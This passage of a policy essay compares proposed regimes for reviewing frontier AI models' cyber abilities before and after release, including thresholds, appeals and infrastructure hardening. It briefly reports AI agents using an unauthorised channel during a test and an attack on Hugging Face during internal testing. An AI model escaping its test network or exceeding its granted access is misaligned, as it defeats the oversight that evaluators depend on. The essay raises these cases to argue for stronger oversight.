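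OpenAI would give the job to CAISI. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by thezvi, reports that Dean Ball, a former White House official, thinks civilian and mostly unclassified testing is the way to keep a review from becoming a licence. But CAISI would need rebuilding first. Ball's June newsletter post *What Should Be Done* says that senior officials fired a new CAISI head within days of hiring him, and that its other staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the time since Mythos. The draft Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

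Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would create a new body instead. He would base it on the organisation that polices American stockbrokers, which the industry funds and the government oversees. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for up to 30 days. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, open or closed, American or foreign, would have to pass them to enter the US market. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* points out that Hassabis does not explain how the body would compel Chinese developers to take part.

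Industry funding would help the body pay enough to hire good testers, who are scarce. Hatheway reports that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. But the funding would also make the testers dependent on the companies they test, although Hassabis wants independent experts to hold most of the board seats.

### Britain and the European Union

AISI tests models by agreement with their developers. It can't make a company submit a model or wait for the results. Yet it has told the public far more than the American reviewers have, including the mistakes in its own test. A developer that disagrees with AISI can release the model anyway, so it has little need to appeal.

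Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has had much stronger powers since August 2026. It can evaluate a general-purpose model, require the provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model if necessary. It can also fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the limit would be $600 million. But a provider does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, and it is too early to know how the Commission will use these powers.

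The table compares the main designs. A dash means that public descriptions of the design do not mention the point.

| Design | What triggers review | Who tests | After a bad result | What the public sees | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified hacking benchmark | NSA and other agencies | No set consequence | Nothing required | None |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's May plan | Spending on training, or AI revenue | CAISI leads | No federal contracts | — | — |
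| Draft Great American AI Act | Frontier development, with most duties for large developers | Private auditors | — | Companies' risk plans | — |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Size of model and company | Registered outside evaluators | Commerce can ask a judge to block the model | Safety plans and model reports | A judge decides |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Published hazard scale | Resident federal examiners | Penalties mainly in defence work | The scale | None |
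| UK practice | Agreement with the developer | AISI | Developer decides | Selected results | Not needed |
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ training operations, or designation | Provider, with checks by the Commission | Restriction, recall or fine | Summary of training data | EU courts |

### Public thresholds with secret tests

A developer can't tell in advance whether its model will cross the classified benchmark's threshold. The export rules that De Mooy uses as a template avoided this problem for encryption by publishing the key length above which a product needed a licence.

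A key is the secret number that unlocks an encrypted message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 56-bit key therefore has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. An exporter knew the key length from its own design and could look up the rule.

A model's hacking ability is harder to know in advance than the strength of encryption. The nearest equivalent to key length is the computing power used in training. De Mooy would pair any limit on training compute with tests for dangerous abilities, because developers can stay just under the limit and better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less computing power.

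A comparable threshold for cyber ability could be a score on a published cyber range. Suppose the government covered any model that, with its safeguards off, completed a simulated office network at least once in $n$ attempts. If the model's true success rate is $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of missing it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a model succeeds in 20 percent of attempts, a test of ten attempts has about an 11 percent chance of missing that ability, while a test of 30 has only about a 0.1 percent chance. A full attempt at one of AISI's ranges cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, so 30 attempts would cost about $2,550, which even a small developer could afford.

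Publishing the range would let developers train their models on it, but a model that scored too high as a result would merely get an unnecessary review. Developers who wanted to avoid review could make a model look weaker by giving it poor tools or too little time. The rules would have to specify the tools and the time allowed, and require officials to run secret tests on some models that scored below the review threshold.

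OpenAI's "Critical" level, a public threshold summarised in Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), describes abilities instead of setting a score. This makes it easier to relate to real harm than a range score, but applying it takes judgement, and OpenAI needed about a month to settle GPT-6 Astra's rating.

Any fixed threshold would also become outdated quickly. If the length of hacking tasks models can finish grows almost sixfold in a year, as AISI's February trend implies, cheap models will soon cross a threshold that only the best models cross today. Officials could instead review models that are clearly better at hacking than the best open-weight model, because those releases are the most likely to give attackers new capabilities.

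In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers instead of particular models. They argue that limits based on a model's characteristics go out of date, and that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model. ARTEX is a good example of the second point. A rule for companies would also cover unreleased models and unannounced updates, such as the one that made Mythos Preview better at hacking. But such a rule would miss a small company with a dangerous model, so a public test of ability would still be useful.

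### Reasons, deadlines and appeals

Besides a deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal, De Mooy wants a review to end in one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to gather evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power. With these intermediate options, if Fable's safeguards were the problem, the government could have asked Anthropic to repair them by a set date before taking the model away from everyone.

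The agency that Rasser wants Congress to create would have proportionate remedies too, including emergency powers. He also wants the United States to work towards mutual recognition with allies, which could let American officials accept AISI's results instead of repeating its tests. That would save time only if the two governments tested for similar things and trusted each other with the details.

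Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even say whether a model went through review, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman has said that OpenAI submitted Astra and found the process "productive", but outsiders can't check what that means. De Mooy proposes that officials publish yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended, none of which would help a hacker.

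Her list leaves out the figure that matters most to a power company, which is how many warnings led to a repair before release.

### When should the review take place?

A review just before release comes too late for some dangers, such as the attack on Hugging Face during an internal test. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for models to be examined before companies deploy them, internally as well as externally. Common Dreams reported that Dario Amodei's November outline would require risk assessments even before a company trains an advanced model.

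Reviewers can't test a model before it is trained, but they could check whether the company can protect the weights from theft and keep agents inside a test network. For example, before OpenAI's July test began, an inspector might have found the unauthorised channel that its agents used.

During internal use, reviewers can watch what the model does in ordinary work and read the records of any incident. They are more likely to catch rare bad behaviour then than in a few days of official tests. California's expert group recommended independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The EU's code of practice for developers calls for safety measures "along the entire model lifecycle", as quoted in Future of Life Institute's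 *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025).

Early review that stops staff from using a model to build the next one can slow development much more than a delayed release. Amodei's outline includes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies could use powerful new models that way. Suppose a company builds a new generation every six months with help from the previous one. If a 90-day wait stretched that to nine months, the company would build four generations in three years instead of six. Amodei wants to slow development, so for him the delay is part of the purpose. Someone worried only about power and water systems should probably prefer inspections that let internal work continue.

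Release is still the best time for some checks, because reviewers don't have nearly the final model and the safeguards its customers will face until then. For an open-weight model, it is also the last chance to act. Later updates need checks too, though a short repeat of the hacking tests might be enough to decide whether an update needs a full review.

### Leaving models alone and fixing the equipment

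Governments could also focus on infrastructure instead of models. Taking a pump controller off the open internet protects it against hackers whether they use American models, Chinese models or no AI. It does not delay releases or give officials power over what companies publish. The attacks of 2026 support this approach, since many intruders simply connected to exposed equipment.

Hardening also does well on the tests for government action that Fist, Khan and colleagues propose in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They favour measures that bring benefits even if the feared risks never appear, don't slow the spread of useful AI, and don't create a regulator someone could misuse. Resilience is one of their seven areas for action, although their main concern is AI that automates AI research.

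Money is the obvious obstacle for small operators. There seems to be no public estimate of the cost of securing them all. If, for example, a contractor's visit to disconnect or shield exposed devices cost $20,000, the $100 million a year proposed for CAISI would pay for 5,000 visits, and $1 billion would pay for 50,000. Replacing old controllers would cost far more. MeriTalk reported that Senate appropriators want more money and staffing protections for CISA and recommended about $2.68 billion. That figure appears to cover the whole agency, so most of it would presumably go to existing work.

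The government could instead require operators to meet security standards, but without funding, this may achieve little in a town where one person runs the water plant. Such requirements can also fail politically. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check water systems' cybersecurity during routine inspections. Several states and water industry groups sued, a court suspended the requirement, and the agency withdrew it.

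Replacing equipment is slow even with funding. If owners replaced it evenly over a 15-year life, only a third would be new after five years. A subsidy would therefore do more good at first if it paid for disconnecting devices from the internet and putting firewalls in front of those that have to stay online.

Hardening can't fully replace review, because an operator with good firewalls still needs to know whether a new model can get past them, and a test before release may be the earliest way to find out. But that warning does little to help a utility that can't afford to act on it. A government that can fund only review or hardening would probably protect more waterworks by paying contractors to do the hardening.
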